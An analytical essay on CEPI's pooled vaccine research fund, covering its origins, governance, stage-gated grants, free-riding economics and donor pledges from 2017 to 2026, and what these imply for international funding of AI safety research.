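# CEPI and Pooled Vaccine Research Funding as a Model for AI Safety Research

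## What CEPI is and how its pooled fund works

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) is a non-profit fund that pays companies, universities and research institutes to develop vaccines against epidemic diseases. Governments and foundations launched it in January 2017. Its head office is in Oslo, and it has other offices in London and Washington. CEPI is a pooled fund, meaning that it combines money from several donors and spends it under one plan. In its strategy for 2027–2031, CEPI reports that it has mobilised more than $4.25 billion over its first decade and supported over 50 vaccine candidates, which are vaccines in development that no regulator has yet approved.

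CEPI's design is also relevant to whether governments and foundations could fund AI safety research across borders in the same way. Answering that question requires first understanding the problem CEPI's founders were trying to solve.

### Why companies neglect epidemic vaccines

Demand for a measles vaccine is steady because there are new children to vaccinate every year, but demand for vaccines against epidemic diseases is less so. Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) had caused only 2,040 recorded cases when CEPI chose it as a target. Lassa fever is far more common, with up to 300,000 cases a year, but nearly all of them occur in West African countries that cannot pay much for a vaccine. CEPI's *Programme Document* (2019), a staff account of how the fund works, attributes the weak commercial incentive to unpredictable outbreaks and the low purchasing power of the countries that would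 benefit most, and describes the chance of a profit as "slim-to-none".

Vaccines for epidemic diseases cost as much to develop as any other. *Establishing a Global Vaccine-Development Fund* (Plotkin, Mahmoud and Farrar, 2015), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, estimated that the capital needed for a new vaccine, including the factory, ranges from $500 million for the simplest to $1 billion or more for the most complex. It also cited an estimate that about 7% of projects that reach preclinical work (laboratory and animal studies) end in a licensed vaccine. At the time, only four large manufacturers still focused on developing vaccines, and they favoured products with big markets.

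Epidemic diseases pose an additional problem for late trials. Phase 1 trials check safety in a small number of healthy adults, perhaps 20. Phase 2 trials give the vaccine to more people and look mainly at whether it provokes an immune response. Phase 3 trials, the largest and most expensive, measure whether the vaccine prevents the disease, which researchers cannot do when nobody is catching it. So a company could pay for everything through phase 2 and then wait years for an outbreak that might never come.

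Governments could fill the gap, but each has a reason to leave it to the others. A global public good benefits all countries, whether or not they paid for it, and one country's use leaves no less for the rest. Examples include knowing which vaccine design works against Lassa fever and stopping an outbreak before it crosses a border. Vaccine doses are not public goods because each can be used only once, so sharing them out is a separate problem from inventing vaccines. Governments can free-ride on a public good, paying little or nothing because others' payments will bring the benefit anyway. If every government does this, the research is underfunded even though all of them would gain from it.

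### From the Ebola epidemic to Davos

The Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016 killed about 11,000 people in West Africa, although vaccine candidates already existed. By 2009 researchers had tested at least seven Ebola vaccines in monkeys, with encouraging results, according to Plotkin and colleagues. Only one of them had entered a phase 1 trial in people before the epidemic, and work on it stopped after that trial. When the epidemic came, companies, governments and charities improvised, and they ran trials in months that normally take years. CEPI (2016), in a concept note from before its launch, attributed that speed to the candidates already in the pipeline and to partners who took "unusual, unsustainable and unrepeatable risks". Even so, the epidemic was waning before anyone in West Africa could get a vaccine.

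Plotkin, Mahmoud and Farrar published their proposal in July 2015, while Ebola cases were still occurring. They wanted an international fund that would start with at least $2 billion, half from governments and half from foundations and industry. Scientists, institutions and small biotechnology firms would compete for grants, and an independent panel would review their applications. The fund would pay for tests in large animals, manufacture to human standards, phase 1 and 2 trials and a small stockpile, renewing grants as projects reached milestones. It would leave phase 3 to a pharmaceutical partner, probably with government help.

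Their main argument was that the Ebola emergency had already cost an estimated $8 billion, four times the sum they asked for. They added that if such a fund had taken just one Ebola vaccine candidate through early human trials before 2014, health workers could have begun vaccinating at the start of the epidemic and might have saved thousands of lives. That is plausible, but it assumes that the fund would have picked Ebola from a long list of neglected diseases and that the chosen candidate would have protected people. The three were also advocates, and Farrar worked at the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity that became one of CEPI's first funders.

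In March 2015, German Chancellor Angela Merkel convened an expert meeting in Berlin, chaired by Bill Gates. Four high-level reviews of the Ebola response concluded that the existing system did not work, and at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2016, governments, companies and charities agreed to look for a new one. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health then housed an interim staff, and an interim board first met in August 2016.

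CEPI launched at Davos on 18 January 2017. Its announcement (CEPI, 2017) named five founders: the World Economic Forum, which had brought the parties together; the charities Wellcome and the Gates Foundation; and the governments of Norway and India. CEPI opened with $460 million of the $1 billion it wanted for its first five years. Its first targets were MERS, Lassa and Nipah, a virus that causes outbreaks in South Asia. Germany and Japan contributed money although they were not founders, while India was still deciding how much to give.

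Much of the $460 million had been promised but not yet paid. Norway was preparing to give about $120 million over five years, Japan was to pay $25 million a year, and Wellcome and the Gates Foundation would each invest $100 million over five years. Germany had committed about $10.6 million for 2017 and planned to add more. The World Economic Forum's *CEPI Initiative Aims to Prepare Vaccines to Speed Up Global Response* (2017) reported promises of $700 million in all. Either way, CEPI started well below the $2 billion of the 2015 proposal. It also departed from the proposal in that large drug companies such as GSK, Merck and Pfizer offered expertise but were not among the launch funders.

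### Who controls the money

CEPI's *Articles of Association* (2025) define it as an independent non-profit association under Norwegian law, with limited liability and a yearly external audit. A donor joins by contributing to the general fund, without having to ratify a treaty.

A board of twelve voting members makes the major decisions. The donors, whom CEPI calls investors, elect four members, three from governments or international organisations and one from the foundations. The board itself elects the other eight, who sit as individuals. Plotkin and colleagues had wanted donors to hold a majority. The World Health Organization (WHO) sends a representative who may speak but not vote. Industry has no reserved seat, though CEPI's published board list includes David Reddy, director general of the drug companies' international federation.

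Donors have more leverage in the Investors Council, where every contributor to the general fund can take a seat. The council must approve any single investment above $100 million before the board can decide on it. CEPI's *Investors Council Terms of Reference* (2022) requires a majority of the members' votes, from members who also account for more than half of the money. Contributions to the current plan count in full, and contributions to earlier plans count at half. A government that gave $100 million under the last plan and $200 million under this one would count as having given $250 million. Contributions also affect elections to the donors' board seats, but on most other matters each member has one vote, however much it paid.

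If the largest donors account for half the money, they can together block a very big award, but they cannot approve one by themselves, and they have no veto over the many smaller awards. They also cannot rewrite the rules alone, because a change to the articles needs two-thirds of all members and separate majorities among the investors and the independent board members. Donors make a real concession by letting people who do not represent them choose most of the projects their money funds.

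### The path of one dollar

A government that pledges support to CEPI may send an observer to the Investors Council for up to six months, without a vote or access to board papers. The pledge becomes a contribution, and the government a full member, once it signs a financial contribution agreement, with the first payment due within three months, and CEPI's board approves its membership. If the government later misses a payment, it returns to observer status, and after six months in arrears it loses its place at the meetings. The council's rules contain no stiffer penalties, though the government's own agreement may. Even if a government stops paying, its citizens keep whatever protection the vaccines bring.

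CEPI pools contributions in a general fund, which the World Bank held for it in 2019. To choose what to fund, CEPI starts from WHO's list of dangerous pathogens. A committee of outside scientists weighs how much harm each disease could do and how feasible a vaccine is, and CEPI publishes a call for proposals. CEPI's *Innovations to Prepare for Future Epidemics and Pandemics* (2026), a call with quarterly deadlines, offers up to $1 million over 18 months for the design and initial testing of a new vaccine candidate, up to $5 million for preclinical proof that it works, and up to five years of support for trials in people.

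CEPI described its selection process in 2019. Staff discard ineligible applications, and experts from inside and outside CEPI score the rest on feasibility, track record, cost and speed. The scientific committee chooses a shortlist, the chief executive makes a recommendation, and the board decides. Before CEPI signs a contract, its reviewers examine the selected applicant's science, finances and legal position, often with a site visit. The technical review ends in "go", "conditional go" or "no-go". In an emergency, CEPI can skip the open call and contract directly.

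CEPI divides the winning developer's project into work packages and releases the money for each in instalments, normally every six months, against quarterly reports. A joint committee of CEPI and developer staff runs the project from day to day. If the developer wants to change the plan by more than 5% of the budget, the request goes to an internal CEPI committee and then to the chief executive. Each package ends with a stage gate, a review of whether the project qualifies for the next package. If it does, the chief executive releases more money. Otherwise, CEPI can end the agreement under criteria that both sides accepted beforehand.

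Most vaccine candidates fail, and CEPI's planners estimated that three to five would have to start preclinical work for one to get through phase 2. When a candidate succeeds, the funding produces trial data and a small stockpile, so that a large trial can start as soon as an outbreak begins. CEPI prefers to leave patents with the developer and write access terms, on matters such as price and supply, into the contract. If a vaccine does make money, CEPI takes a share and returns it to the pool. The original plan, like the 2015 proposal, stopped at phase 2, but the 2026 call also covers phase 3.

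All this is CEPI's own account of its procedure. Staff wrote the 2019 document without putting it before the board, though they drew largely on texts the board had approved. The account is good evidence of how the process was designed, but it doesn't show whether managers actually stop weak projects, which is the hard part of funding in stages.

### What CEPI leaves to others

CEPI has no laboratories. Developers do the research, and networks of outside laboratories run animal studies and standardised tests for them. CEPI's secretariat consists of scientists, lawyers and finance staff, and in October 2018 it asked the board for permission to grow from 42 people to 66. CEPI does not deliver vaccines, and it expects to hand over products that reach the market to Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. Under its strategy for 2027–2031, CEPI also leaves setting immunisation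 policy, leading disease surveillance and building factories to others.

CEPI also leaves most pull funding to others. Pull funding is a promise to pay for a result, for example by committing to buy a vaccine that works. CEPI's grants are push funding, which pays for research as it happens, whether or not it succeeds. Push funding suits a university or small firm that could never finance trials on the promise of a later reward, but the funder has to pick projects and absorb the failures, which is why CEPI uses reviews and gates. With pull funding, developers choose the projects and bear the failures, so the buyer must be able to describe in advance what it will pay for, and developers must believe that it will pay.

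A vaccine with no market may need both push and pull incentives. In May 2026, during an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, one of the viruses that cause Ebola disease, CEPI's *Call for Proposals* (2026) warned developers that no established commercial market existed yet. CEPI added that it was working with Gavi, WHO and others to combine the two kinds of incentive. CEPI was acknowledging that grants may get a vaccine as far as trials without getting anyone to make it in quantity.

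### Why the comparison with AI safety arises

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Like the knowledge behind a vaccine, its results can be used by one country without leaving less for others. Once a team publishes a method for detecting that a model is deceiving its users, engineers anywhere can apply it, so each government can wait for another to pay. Such methods also have few direct customers, mainly the frontier developers, the handful of companies that build the most capable AI models. Those companies will pay for work that makes their own products dependable, but they have less reason to pay for findings that help their rivals equally. The comparison with vaccines is weaker on funding, because the countries that need a Lassa vaccine cannot afford to develop one, whereas frontier developers could pay for a great deal of alignment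 research if they chose to or if governments made them.

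## Economic models of why countries underfund prevention and what a pooled fund returns

Whether a government pays for shared research depends largely on how much of the benefit reaches its own citizens. Suppose each dollar of vaccine research averts $20 of expected loss worldwide (the size of a loss multiplied by its probability), and one country bears 3% of that loss. Each dollar produces a net gain of $19 worldwide, but the country gets back only $0.60 and so loses $0.40. A government that counts only national benefits will therefore refuse to pay. The $20 is illustrative, but whatever the return, such a government pays alone only if its country's share of the losses, multiplied by the worldwide return on a dollar, exceeds $1. At a return of $20, that share must exceed 5%.

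### What a conditional pledge changes

Now suppose that ten such countries each promise a dollar on condition that the other nine pay too. Each country's decision then brings in $10 of research, which averts $200 of losses. The country's own share of that is 3%, so it avoids $6 of losses for the $1 it spends.

The condition is the main reason for a country to pay. If the other nine were going to pay anyway, a country that stayed out would receive nine times $0.60, or $5.40, without contributing, whereas paying would leave it with $5 after its contribution. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) similarly argue in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* that a country is more likely to take part in a joint vaccine programme if it believes the programme will collapse without it.

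If one of the ten countries drops out, the other nine still gain $4.40 each by continuing, so their threat to close the fund is not very credible. In this example, only a pact of two countries is safe from defection, because each gets $1.20 for its dollar and neither would continue alone if the other left. A larger pool needs something beyond national self-interest to keep its members, such as diplomatic pressure or concern for people abroad, because losing a seat on CEPI's council is a mild penalty.

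A large economy can gain by funding prevention alone. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2022), in *The Value of Pandemic Preparedness*, put expected pandemic losses at $800 billion a year, of which $130 billion, or about 16%, would fall on the European Union. If a dollar of prevention averted $20 of losses worldwide, the EU would get back $3.25 and would gain by paying alone, provided its members acted as one. But returns fall as spending grows. The EU would stop once another dollar averted only about $6 worldwide, although the world would gain from more spending until the last dollar averted $1. When the EU stopped, the country with 3% of the losses would get back only $0.18 on a dollar of its own, so it would pay nothing. Even with free-riding, then, a few large economies may still fund a public good, but with too little money.

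### Total effort, best effort and the weakest participant

The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) that countries' incentives to contribute to a public good depend on how their contributions combine. Some goods depend on total effort. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted, so every country's cuts help and each country is tempted to leave the cutting to others. Other goods depend on the single best effort. One successful mission is enough to deflect an asteroid, and a country with enough at stake may pay for it alone. Others depend on the weakest participant. Smallpox could have spread again from any country that failed to eliminate it, so richer countries had good reason to pay for campaigns in poorer ones.

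Although one working vaccine design is enough for everyone, the search for it behaves more like a total-effort good than a single-best-effort one, because nobody knows beforehand which design will work and each extra candidate raises the chance of success. Pooling helps most with total-effort goods.

Alignment research is similar to vaccine research at the stage of discovery but differs in how the results protect people. A vaccine protects the people who take it even if a neighbouring country refuses it. If an AI system could cause harm on a global scale, a safety method protects people only when every developer capable of building such a system applies it, so everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer. A pooled fund can pay for the method, but it can't make companies use it. This limit matters less for ordinary failures, such as a chatbot that gives bad advice, because the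 harm falls on the developer's own customers and the developer has a reason to fix it.

### What pandemics cost and what preparation returns

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) estimate that the real counterpart to the illustrative $20 is an average loss of $712 billion a year, 73% of it from deaths. They took the pattern of epidemic severity from historical records going back to 1600, and the current frequency of epidemics from the latest 20 years of data, in seven of which a detectable epidemic occurred. This put the chance of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 at about 1% a year. They valued a life at $1.3 million, a global average, used five past epidemics to estimate lost output, and added the future earnings that children lose when schools close.

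They then modelled a programme to build vaccine factories and secure supplies before the next pandemic, costing $60 billion up front and $5 billion a year afterwards. The world could then vaccinate 70% of its population within six months, about seven months sooner than if governments waited for the pandemic and then spent as fast as they could. In today's money, the programme would cost $35 billion more than waiting and bring $539 billion more in benefits, or about $15 for each extra dollar, counting only the next serious pandemic.

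The result is fairly robust. When Glennerster and colleagues changed their main inputs one at a time, the smallest net gain was $288 billion, which assumed that vaccines would prevent 30% of the remaining harm instead of 50%. Both percentages are guesses. The factory costs came from an earlier model based on news reports and interviews with industry experts. The estimated yearly loss also depends heavily on rare disasters. Glennerster and colleagues capped the severity of any pandemic at the highest credible estimate for the 1918 flu, and removing the cap doubles the loss to about $1.5 trillion a year. Historical records cannot show which version is right, because events that large have hardly ever happened.

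The $15 return comes from a model of factories, which CEPI leaves to others, so it shouldn't be read as CEPI's return. A country with its own factories can vaccinate its own people first. Glennerster and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain $61 billion by running such a programme alone, and Brazil $15 billion. They conclude that some country would invest even without an international agreement, although each investment eases competition for doses and so gives other countries less reason to invest. Published research gives the country that paid for it much less of a head start, so free-riding should be a bigger problem for what CEPI funds than for factories.

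### The price of finding one vaccine that works

The cost estimate closest to CEPI's own kind of work comes from *Estimating the cost of vaccine development against epidemic infectious diseases* (Gouglas, Le and colleagues, 2018). Gouglas and colleagues listed 224 vaccine candidates for 11 diseases, from preclinical work to phase 2, and used regression to estimate costs. They found that taking one vaccine from preclinical work to the end of phase 2a, the smaller first part of phase 2, would cost $31–68 million if nothing failed. Allowing for failures, they estimated that getting at least one vaccine that far for each of the 11 diseases would cost a minimum of $2.8–3.7 billion.

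The estimate averages roughly $250–340 million for each of the 11 diseases, five to eight times what a vaccine would cost if no candidate failed. Most of the money in such a programme therefore goes to candidates that will not succeed. Three diseases at that average would cost $0.8–1.0 billion, close to the $1 billion CEPI wanted for its first five years and first three targets. However, the full range for all 11 diseases is wide, at $1.2–8.4 billion, and excludes the cost of large trials and factories.

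Funding more vaccine candidates raises the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose each has a 10% chance and they succeed or fail independently. A country that pays for one candidate alone then has a 10% chance of getting a vaccine, but if 16 countries pay for one each and share the results, the chance for all of them rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or just over 81%. Each further candidate adds less than the one before. The 17th raises the chance by under two percentage points, and reaching 90% takes 22 candidates.

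It is optimistic to assume that vaccine candidates succeed or fail independently. Suppose there is a 30% chance that every candidate for a disease fails, perhaps because the immune response they are all designed to produce does not protect people. If each candidate still has a 10% chance overall, 16 of them give a 64% chance of at least one success, and no number of candidates can raise that chance above 70%.

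Glennerster and colleagues build the same effect into their model. They divide vaccines into mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions for making part of the virus, and all other kinds. They assume a 50% chance that both groups produce a successful vaccine, a 15% chance that only mRNA does and a 15% chance that only the others do. Each group therefore has a 65% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 80%, compared with 88% if the two were independent.

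A fund that sees all the applications can guard against shared failure by choosing candidates that work in different ways, which 16 separate governments might not manage. A pooled fund could do the same for alignment research, where many projects rely on people judging whether a model's answers are good and would fail together if people can't do that for very capable models. For alignment, however, even the 10% figure would be made up. Vaccine developers have decades of trial records and a regulator who decides what counts as success, but alignment researchers have no agreed test that would show a method works on systems more capable than today's.

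### The value of a vaccine in 100 days

CEPI's best-known claim about its value concerns the 100 Days Mission, its goal of having a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* reports that meeting the goal for COVID-19 could have averted 8.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. The figure comes from Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*. They fitted a standard epidemic model, which moves people between susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered groups, to excess deaths in 180 countries and territories, excluding China. Then they reran the pandemic with vaccination starting on 20 April 2020, 100 days after the virus's genome was published and 232 days before vaccination actually began.

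In that rerun, vaccines averted another 8.33 million deaths, 57% of the excess deaths in the period. The estimate assumes that governments kept restrictions in place for as long as they actually did. If they had lifted restrictions as people got vaccinated, the figure would have been 5.76 million, and the average country would have had 70 fewer days of restrictions. If manufacturing and health services had also been better, the original 8.33 million would have risen to 11.01 million.

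The study assumed that a vaccine was available within 100 days, that it worked as well as the real ones, and that each country gave out doses at its historical pace. It didn't model how anyone would produce a vaccine that quickly. The last assumption is a strong one, because Glennerster and colleagues attribute most of the two-year wait for enough doses to the time manufacturers needed to scale up, and starting the same roll-out in April 2020 would have required factories that were not ready. CEPI paid for the study, which reports that funders had no role in the design or analysis, though one author sits unpaid on CEPI's scientific advisory board. The number is best read as the value of having a vaccine 232 days earlier if everything else went to plan.

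Barnsley and colleagues value the years of life that meeting the 100-day goal would save at $14.35 trillion. Given the 1% yearly risk from Glennerster and colleagues, meeting the goal would be worth roughly $143 billion a year. CEPI has raised about $425 million a year over its first decade, so it would cover its cost by raising the chance of meeting the goal by about 0.3 percentage points. That is a small increase, even if part of the credit would belong to whoever paid for factories and clinics. Nobody has measured whether CEPI has achieved it.

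In the study, high-income countries account for 16% of the deaths averted, and lower-middle-income countries for more than half. But economists assign a higher monetary value to lives in richer countries, because people there can pay more to avoid risk, and on that measure 57% of the benefit goes to high-income countries. By this accounting, a group of rich donors acting together could justify paying for the whole programme from its own gains, although most of the people saved would live elsewhere.

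### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

No comparable record exists for AI, but in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to work out how much a society should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. He notes that US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they weigh safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's average income. He adds that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during COVID-19 in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

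In the model, people decide how much of their income to give up for safety during a period of about ten years, and the risk strikes once at the end of it. The risk that remains is

δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φe^(−αx)]

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, x is spending as a share of income and α is how quickly spending works. Each further dollar removes the same fraction of whatever removable risk is left, so the absolute gains shrink. People in the model care only about their own lives and give no weight to future generations.

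| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending | 1% | 0–2% | Jones's choice, well below the medians of 5% or 10% in a survey of AI researchers |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% | Guess |
| Part of that share removed by spending one year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% | Guess |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million | US government practice |
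| Years until the risk strikes | 10 | 5–20 | Guess from the pace of AI progress |

At the baseline, Jones finds that the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the table, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the runs it is zero, because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said the sensible minimum is 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

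The spending in Jones's baseline result, however, seems to cost more than the safety it buys. Jones values the rest of an average life at about 180 years of consumption, so cutting the risk of losing it by 0.33 percentage points is worth about 0.6 years of consumption. Giving up 15.8% of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years of consumption. This appears to happen because the model counts ten years of spending when it calculates the fall in risk but only one year of lost consumption when it calculates the cost. Counting all ten years, the first dollar buys about $0.42 of safety at the baseline, and the best choice is to spend nothing. With a risk of 5%, the lower of the survey's medians, the first dollar buys about $2.10, and the best choice is to spend around 8% of GDP. Jones's broad conclusion may therefore survive, but only if the risk is higher than his 1% baseline or there are cheaper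 ways of reducing it.

How much safety a dollar buys matters even more, and nobody has data on it. Jones's baseline assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Under that assumption, with a 1% risk and the correction above, a country with 3% of the world economy would get back about a cent on its first dollar. If the same reduction in risk took a hundredth of the money, the country would get back $1.27 and would gain by funding the research alone. In this framework, whether free-riding holds back AI safety research at all depends on an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

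In his slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised doubts about the other inputs. COVID-19 killed identifiable people and the cost of responding to it was fairly clear, but it is less clear how an AI catastrophe would happen or what the safety money would buy. Survey estimates of the risk may reflect how the questions were worded and researchers' overconfidence. Lashkari also questioned whether a society should treat extinction as the sum of individual deaths, and whether anyone can separate safety spending from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. That last doubt matters for a research fund because the fund would control only the spending, not the pace of development.

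Jones's model has no countries, so it leaves out free-riding between them. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a comment on his paper, points out that he doesn't specify who would do the spending. A government that pays for vaccines can give them to its own citizens first, but it can't keep the benefit of a lower extinction risk for itself. She looked at asteroid defence as a test, because an asteroid could also kill people everywhere. The United States and Europe pay for nearly all of it, much as Barrett's account of single best effort would predict, but they spend little. By Chevalier's rough estimate, US spending since 2015 implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the benchmark she takes from Jones.

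The estimate assumes that doubling the spending would have doubled the protection. If the first successful asteroid deflection test, in 2022, provided most of the protection available, the low cost per life may only show that asteroid defence was cheap. The comparison is better evidence of who pays for protection than of whether they spend enough on it.

Chevalier expects free-riding to be worse for AI, because countries can profit from developing it. They can rely on alignment research that others have funded, and they may also speed up their own AI development if the United States restricts its own, which would cancel part of the gain in safety. A research fund mainly faces the free-riding problem, unless developers respond to better safety methods by building riskier systems sooner.

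## Donor accounts from 2017 to 2026

Free-riding models predict that a few large economies will pay for epidemic vaccine research, but too little, and that everyone else will pay almost nothing. CEPI publishes tables of what each donor has given, so anyone can check that prediction. The tables are good evidence of who paid and under which plan, but poor evidence of motive, because a payment out of national self-interest looks the same in the accounts as one out of concern for people abroad. They also mix signed contributions with pledges.

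### Who has paid

CEPI's eight largest donors have given or pledged about $3.5 billion since 2017, roughly four-fifths of the total, according to its investor table of 29 April 2026. The split by plan below comes from CEPI's *Investors Overview* (2023) and is as of 20 December 2023. The figures below are in millions of US dollars and include pledges.

| Donor | CEPI 1.0 (2017–2021) | CEPI 2.0 (2022–2026), at December 2023 | All plans, at April 2026 |
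|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 367 | 330 | 776 |
| Britain | 334 | 234 | 574 |
| Norway | 402 | 179 | 573 |
| Japan | 221 | 300 | 521 |
| European Commission | 199 | 105 | 298 |
| Wellcome | 89 | 192 | 281 |
| Gates Foundation | 120 | 155 | 275 |
| United States | 12 | 150 | 217 |

The first two columns don't add up to the last, because some donors have promised more since 2023 and exchange rates change.

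Germany, Britain, Norway and Japan together account for about 56% of the total, down only slightly from about 57% in December 2023. Under the weighting CEPI uses for awards above $100 million, the four would hold roughly 58% of the money on the 2023 figures, if COVID-19 money counts like any other. In that case, they could block such an award by acting together.

The table has no separate lines for China, India or France, although India was a founder of CEPI. France does pay indirectly, through the EU budget.

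The donor list fits the models badly. Norway has about half a percent of the world economy. If it also bears about that share of pandemic losses, paying alone would be in its national interest only if each dollar averted more than $200 of losses worldwide. Yet Norway has given more than two and a half times as much as the United States, whose economy is about sixty times larger. The American government has also given less than either Wellcome or the Gates Foundation. Norway helped to found CEPI, hosts its head office and has a long tradition of generous aid, and these facts seem to explain its place near the top better than any calculation of avoided losses.

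Most frontier AI developers are American or Chinese, and the governments of those two countries have the most influence over them. If an AI safety fund had the same pattern of donors as CEPI, one of those governments would give little and the other nothing. That would be a problem because a safety method protects people from a global catastrophe only if those companies use it. CEPI doesn't have this problem, since a vaccine paid for by Norway and Japan works just as well in Texas.

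### Emergency money and core money

Critics of pooled funds often worry that money will surge after a disaster and then dry up. CEPI's first plan looks like a clear example. It raised about $2.1 billion, twice its $1 billion target, but about 63% of that was for COVID-19. Core money, which pays for CEPI's standing programme, came to $789 million, a fifth below the target.

The second plan also raised about $2.1 billion in total. Core money more than doubled, to $1,702 million, but the second plan still did worse against its target, because the target had grown to $3.5 billion and core money covered only 49% of it.

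Some of the increase may not be new money. *CEPI hopeful despite underwhelming replenishment* (Ravelo, 2022), an article for the development news service Devex, reported that CEPI's total at the March 2022 fundraising summit included $236 million rolled over from its COVID-19 work. Spain also moved an $85 million pledge from the first plan to the second. If CEPI counts both sums as core money, removing them lowers the second plan's core money to about $1,381 million, which is still 75% more than the first plan's.

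The 2022 summit went badly. CEPI announced just over $1.5 billion, of which about $1.3 billion was new. Canada and Saudi Arabia, which had given $89 million and $150 million to the first plan, pledged nothing. CEPI's chief executive, Richard Hatchett, told Ravelo that some partners weren't yet ready to announce and that more would follow. By December 2023 the total for the second plan had reached $2.0 billion, including $74 million from Canada, but it grew by only about $0.1 billion over the next 28 months.

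Hatchett also said that it is harder to raise money for research than for vaccines or medicines. When a government buys doses, he said, "the donor knows exactly what they are purchasing", and with research it does not. Jaume Vidal, a policy adviser at the campaign group Health Action International, added that CEPI lacks the community groups that lobby for the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, and that it is hard to argue for preparing for something that hasn't happened yet. The uncertain product and the lack of lobbyists are both bigger problems for alignment research, which has no patients to lobby for it and whose researchers can't describe the finished product even as precisely as "a vaccine against Lassa fever".

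The turnover of donors between the first two plans is less alarming by amount than by number. Of the 31 governments and public bodies that contributed to the first plan, ten had given or pledged nothing to the second by December 2023. Nine of them, including Belgium, Denmark and Malaysia, had given about $26 million in total, and the tenth was Saudi Arabia. Four new public donors joined, though only Spain brought more than $1 million. The emergency money was volatile, as one would expect, but the core donors mostly stayed.

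### Four donors from plan to plan

Individual governments' headline pledges show more clearly than the totals what each is prepared to pay when there is no emergency.

Norway has been the steadiest donor. At CEPI's launch it was preparing to give about $120 million over five years. It pledged about 1 billion kroner ($111 million) at the 2022 summit and 1 billion kroner again ($106 million) in September 2026. Its total contributions under the first plan were much larger, but they included 2 billion kroner (roughly $210 million) for COVID-19. Apart from the COVID-19 money, Norway's commitment has barely changed in a decade, so it has shrunk after inflation.

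Britain pledged £160 million to CEPI's second plan (UK government, *UK pledges £160 million to boost global vaccine development*) and has offered "up to" £100 million for the third, a cut of at least 37.5%. It has been cutting other aid too, and its latest pledge to Gavi, the vaccine-buying alliance, fell by nearly 25%. The deeper cut to CEPI may suggest that ministers find it easier to cut research than the supply of vaccines children are already getting, but that is a guess based on two pledges.

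Germany increased its funding from about $10.6 million for 2017 and is now CEPI's largest donor. Much of the increase came with the pandemic, and CEPI's accounting makes the rest hard to trace. Germany pledged $87 million at the 2022 summit, but by the end of 2023 CEPI credited it with $330 million for the second plan. At least part of the difference is probably because CEPI counted money for COVID-19 work in 2021 as an advance payment toward that plan. By February 2026 Germany had also made early pledges to the third plan, before any of the other governments discussed here had announced theirs.

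The United States gave the first plan $12 million while spending far more on its own contracts with COVID-19 vaccine companies. In 2022 it pledged $150 million over three years. Congress also set aside $100 million for CEPI that spring, and Jenny Blair of the health charity PATH told Ravelo that this could become the "new benchmark" for each year's budget. At that rate the United States would have given about $400 million by early 2026, but its total since CEPI's launch was $217 million. The United States was not among the donors that CEPI named in May or September 2026, under an administration that has ended funding for Gavi and cancelled a contract for a bird flu vaccine.

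The United States still funds epidemic vaccines. In October 2026 the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, the US agency that pays for emergency vaccines and drugs, gave the non-profit developer IAVI (2026) $36 million, under a contract worth up to $99 million, for a vaccine against Bundibugyo virus. CEPI was already funding IAVI's work on the same vaccine. A direct contract lets the American government choose the developer and set the terms, which it can't do as one of many voters in a pool. The models predict that a large economy will behave this way.

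### Pledges for 2027–2031

CEPI estimates that its third plan will cost $3.6 billion. By February 2026 it had $1.1 billion in hand and was seeking another $2.5 billion. Ravelo (2026) reports in *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks* that the money in hand consisted of the early German pledges and earlier funding from backers such as the Gates Foundation and Wellcome, carried over for vaccine programmes already under way; a good part of it is therefore not new.

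Five donors announced pledges in May and September 2026.

| Donor | Pledge for the third plan | Period | Second plan, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | up to €73.7 million | 2026 and 2027 | same annual level |
| Singapore | $12 million | 2027–2030 | $15 million |
| Norway | 1 billion kroner ($106 million) | 2027–2031 | $111 million at the 2022 summit |
| Britain | up to £100 million ($134 million) | 2027–2031 | £160 million |
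| Ethiopia | no figure announced | 2027–2031 | $0.3 million |

Only about half of the European money that CEPI (2026) presented as support for its third plan falls within that plan. The money covers 2026 and 2027 at the current annual rate, and 2026 is the last year of the second plan. About €37 million therefore falls under the second plan, leaving a little over $40 million for the third. The total could also be lower, because the Commission offered "up to" €73.7 million, according to the Emirates news agency WAM (2026).

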